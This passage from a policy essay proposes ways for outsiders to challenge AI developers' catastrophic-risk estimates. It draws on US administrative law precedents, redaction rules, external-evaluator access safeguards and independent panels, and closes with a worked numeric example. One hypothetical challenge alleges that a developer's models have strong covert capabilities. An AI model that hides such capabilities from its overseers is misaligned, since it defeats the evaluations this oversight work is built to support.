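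### A duty to answer

One way Americans can challenge a federal agency's reasoning is to comment on a regulation it proposes. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires the agency to let the public comment, and courts require it to respond to the significant comments.

A case about cement shows what this duty can achieve. In the early 1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency set limits on dust from new cement plants and released the details of its tests only afterwards. Manufacturers submitted an expert's criticisms, which the agency didn't answer properly. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent the limits back and told the agency to respond. The court also objected to rules based on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knew. The agency then replied, and the court upheld the limits in 1975. The court let the agency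 choose the limits but required it to show that it had considered the objections.

The duty doesn't help everyone equally. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee examined more than 30 regulations and almost 1,700 comments. Agencies appeared to change their rules to suit businesses but not other groups. One possible reason is that businesses can pay for detailed analysis. If so, funding for independent challengers would make a right to challenge AI estimates more useful.

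The Information Quality Act of 2000 is closer to what AI critics need, because it also covers information that agencies publish outside regulations. Under the Act's guidelines, influential analyses should be transparent enough for a qualified outsider to redo them. Affected people can ask for a correction and appeal if the agency refuses. In 2019, the White House budget office told agencies to reply within 120 days, answer each argument, and assign appeals to officials who hadn't handled the original request.

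But the agency still judges its own work. The Salt Institute, an industry group, used the Act to demand the data behind government advice on salt and blood pressure. In 2006, a federal appeals court ruled that the Act gives nobody a legal right to information or to its correctness.

Companies can also use the Act to cast doubt on inconvenient science. In 2002, an industry-backed group and Kansas corn growers challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's statements that the weedkiller atrazine disrupts hormones, arguing that there was no validated test for this effect. The request might have been fair in itself, but it held the agency to a standard of proof that new risks can rarely meet. AI developers could demand the same standard of proof from anyone who gives a high estimate.

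Neither law applies to a private company's risk report. A version for AI developers would need a filter, or a developer could spend all its time answering trivial complaints. A sensible filter would require a reply only if the challenger shows that the proposed change could at least double the estimate, alter its verbal level or move it across a threshold. If the challenger can't calculate this because the developer has withheld a number, the developer should have to do the calculation.

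### When the decisive step is redacted

Redaction can defeat all these arrangements, because a critic can't challenge a step that nobody outside the company has seen. American courts have dealt with a similar problem. When the Federal Communications Commission made rules for sending internet traffic over power lines, it relied partly on staff studies that it published with passages removed. Amateur radio operators, who feared interference, sued.

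In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the court held that the Commission couldn't rely on parts of a study and hide the rest. It also told the Commission to explain its choice of one parameter, the rate at which interference fades with distance. The Commission released the missing passages. In 2011 it largely kept its rules, including the parameter, and gave a fuller explanation.

That remedy won't suit every AI risk report, since some of the missing passages might help someone build a weapon. Under the Information Quality Act guidelines, an agency with a compelling reason not to release its data or methods must do especially rigorous robustness checks and disclose what they were. An AI developer could similarly publish the verdicts it reaches with and without the secret evidence. The redaction matters little if the risk is "low" either way, but if it rises to "moderate" without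 the evidence, readers know that the verdict depends on something they can't see.

Someone independent then has to examine that evidence. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested tiers of disclosure based on people's security clearance and legal role. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list safeguards that other industries already use, such as supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically, and records of every file a visitor opens. They also describe software interfaces that let evaluators study a model's internal workings without being able to copy the model. They think such measures can probably keep the security risks manageable, although the measures would take up the developer's staff time.

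Under California's SB 813, a verification organisation that redacts its own documents must describe what it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years. A similar rule for developers would be useful because a later investigator could check whether a redaction had hidden something dangerous or merely embarrassing.

### A worked challenge

In the invented model, the developer's central estimate is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the total rises in proportion to each input in the register. Suppose the government's limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to this central estimate, and a law gives outsiders a right to challenge the estimate.

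A university researcher challenges the 2% in the register, citing a new trial in which people using the developer's current AI model succeeded 12% of the time. That change alone would raise the risk to 6 in 10,000. The researcher adds that better odds would attract more attackers, and argues for assuming one attempt a year instead of 0.5, which would bring the risk to 12 in 10,000. The submission includes the calculation, the researcher's sources of funding, and the evidence that would make the researcher withdraw each point.

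The developer has 120 days to publish a reply. For each point, it must accept the new value, reject it with evidence, or propose another, and then recalculate the total. It can't just restate its confidence in the overall assessment. In this case, the developer answers that people in the trial had expert coaching that real attackers would lack, and proposes 6% as the chance of success. It rejects the increase in attempts because it has seen no sign that attackers know their odds.

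The table gives the yearly risk per 10,000 for each combination of values.

| Chance of success | 0.5 attempts a year | 1 attempt a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (original) | 1 | 2 |
| 6% (developer's reply) | 3 | 6 |
| 12% (researcher) | 6 | 12 |

Only one combination exceeds the limit of 10 in 10,000. The risk reaches that limit at about 0.83 attempts a year if the chance of success is 12%, and at about 1.67 if the chance is 6%. The two sides can therefore leave many details unsettled and focus on how much the coaching helped and whether attempts are likely to rise above 0.83 a year.

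Outsiders can use the same procedure, without numbers, to contest a written verdict. For example, a challenger could submit evidence that Anthropic's models have strong covert capabilities, contrary to its August report, and ask which level of risk would then apply. Anthropic would have to name a level or explain why the evidence didn't change its view.

If the researcher and the developer still disagree, the case goes to a small panel drawn at random from a list of qualified reviewers. None of them has worked for either side. A fund that all developers pay into covers their fees. The panel can read the confidential trial records. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop discussed a much larger body modelled on the UN's climate panel, but noted that the UN panel had been vulnerable to political pressure and that broad participation makes consensus harder. A small panel suits a dispute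 about two inputs, and a larger body could later compare the results of many such disputes.

Suppose the panel finds that the coaching made little difference, so 12% is the better figure, but that nobody has good evidence on the number of attempts. The developer must replace its estimate with a range of 6 to 12 in 10,000, publish the panel's reasons, and add a trigger to the register for any new evidence about attempts. The panel's job ends there, because how much risk the public should accept is a political question. The regulator decides whether the developer may keep selling a system whose risk might be above the limit, and must publish its reasons.
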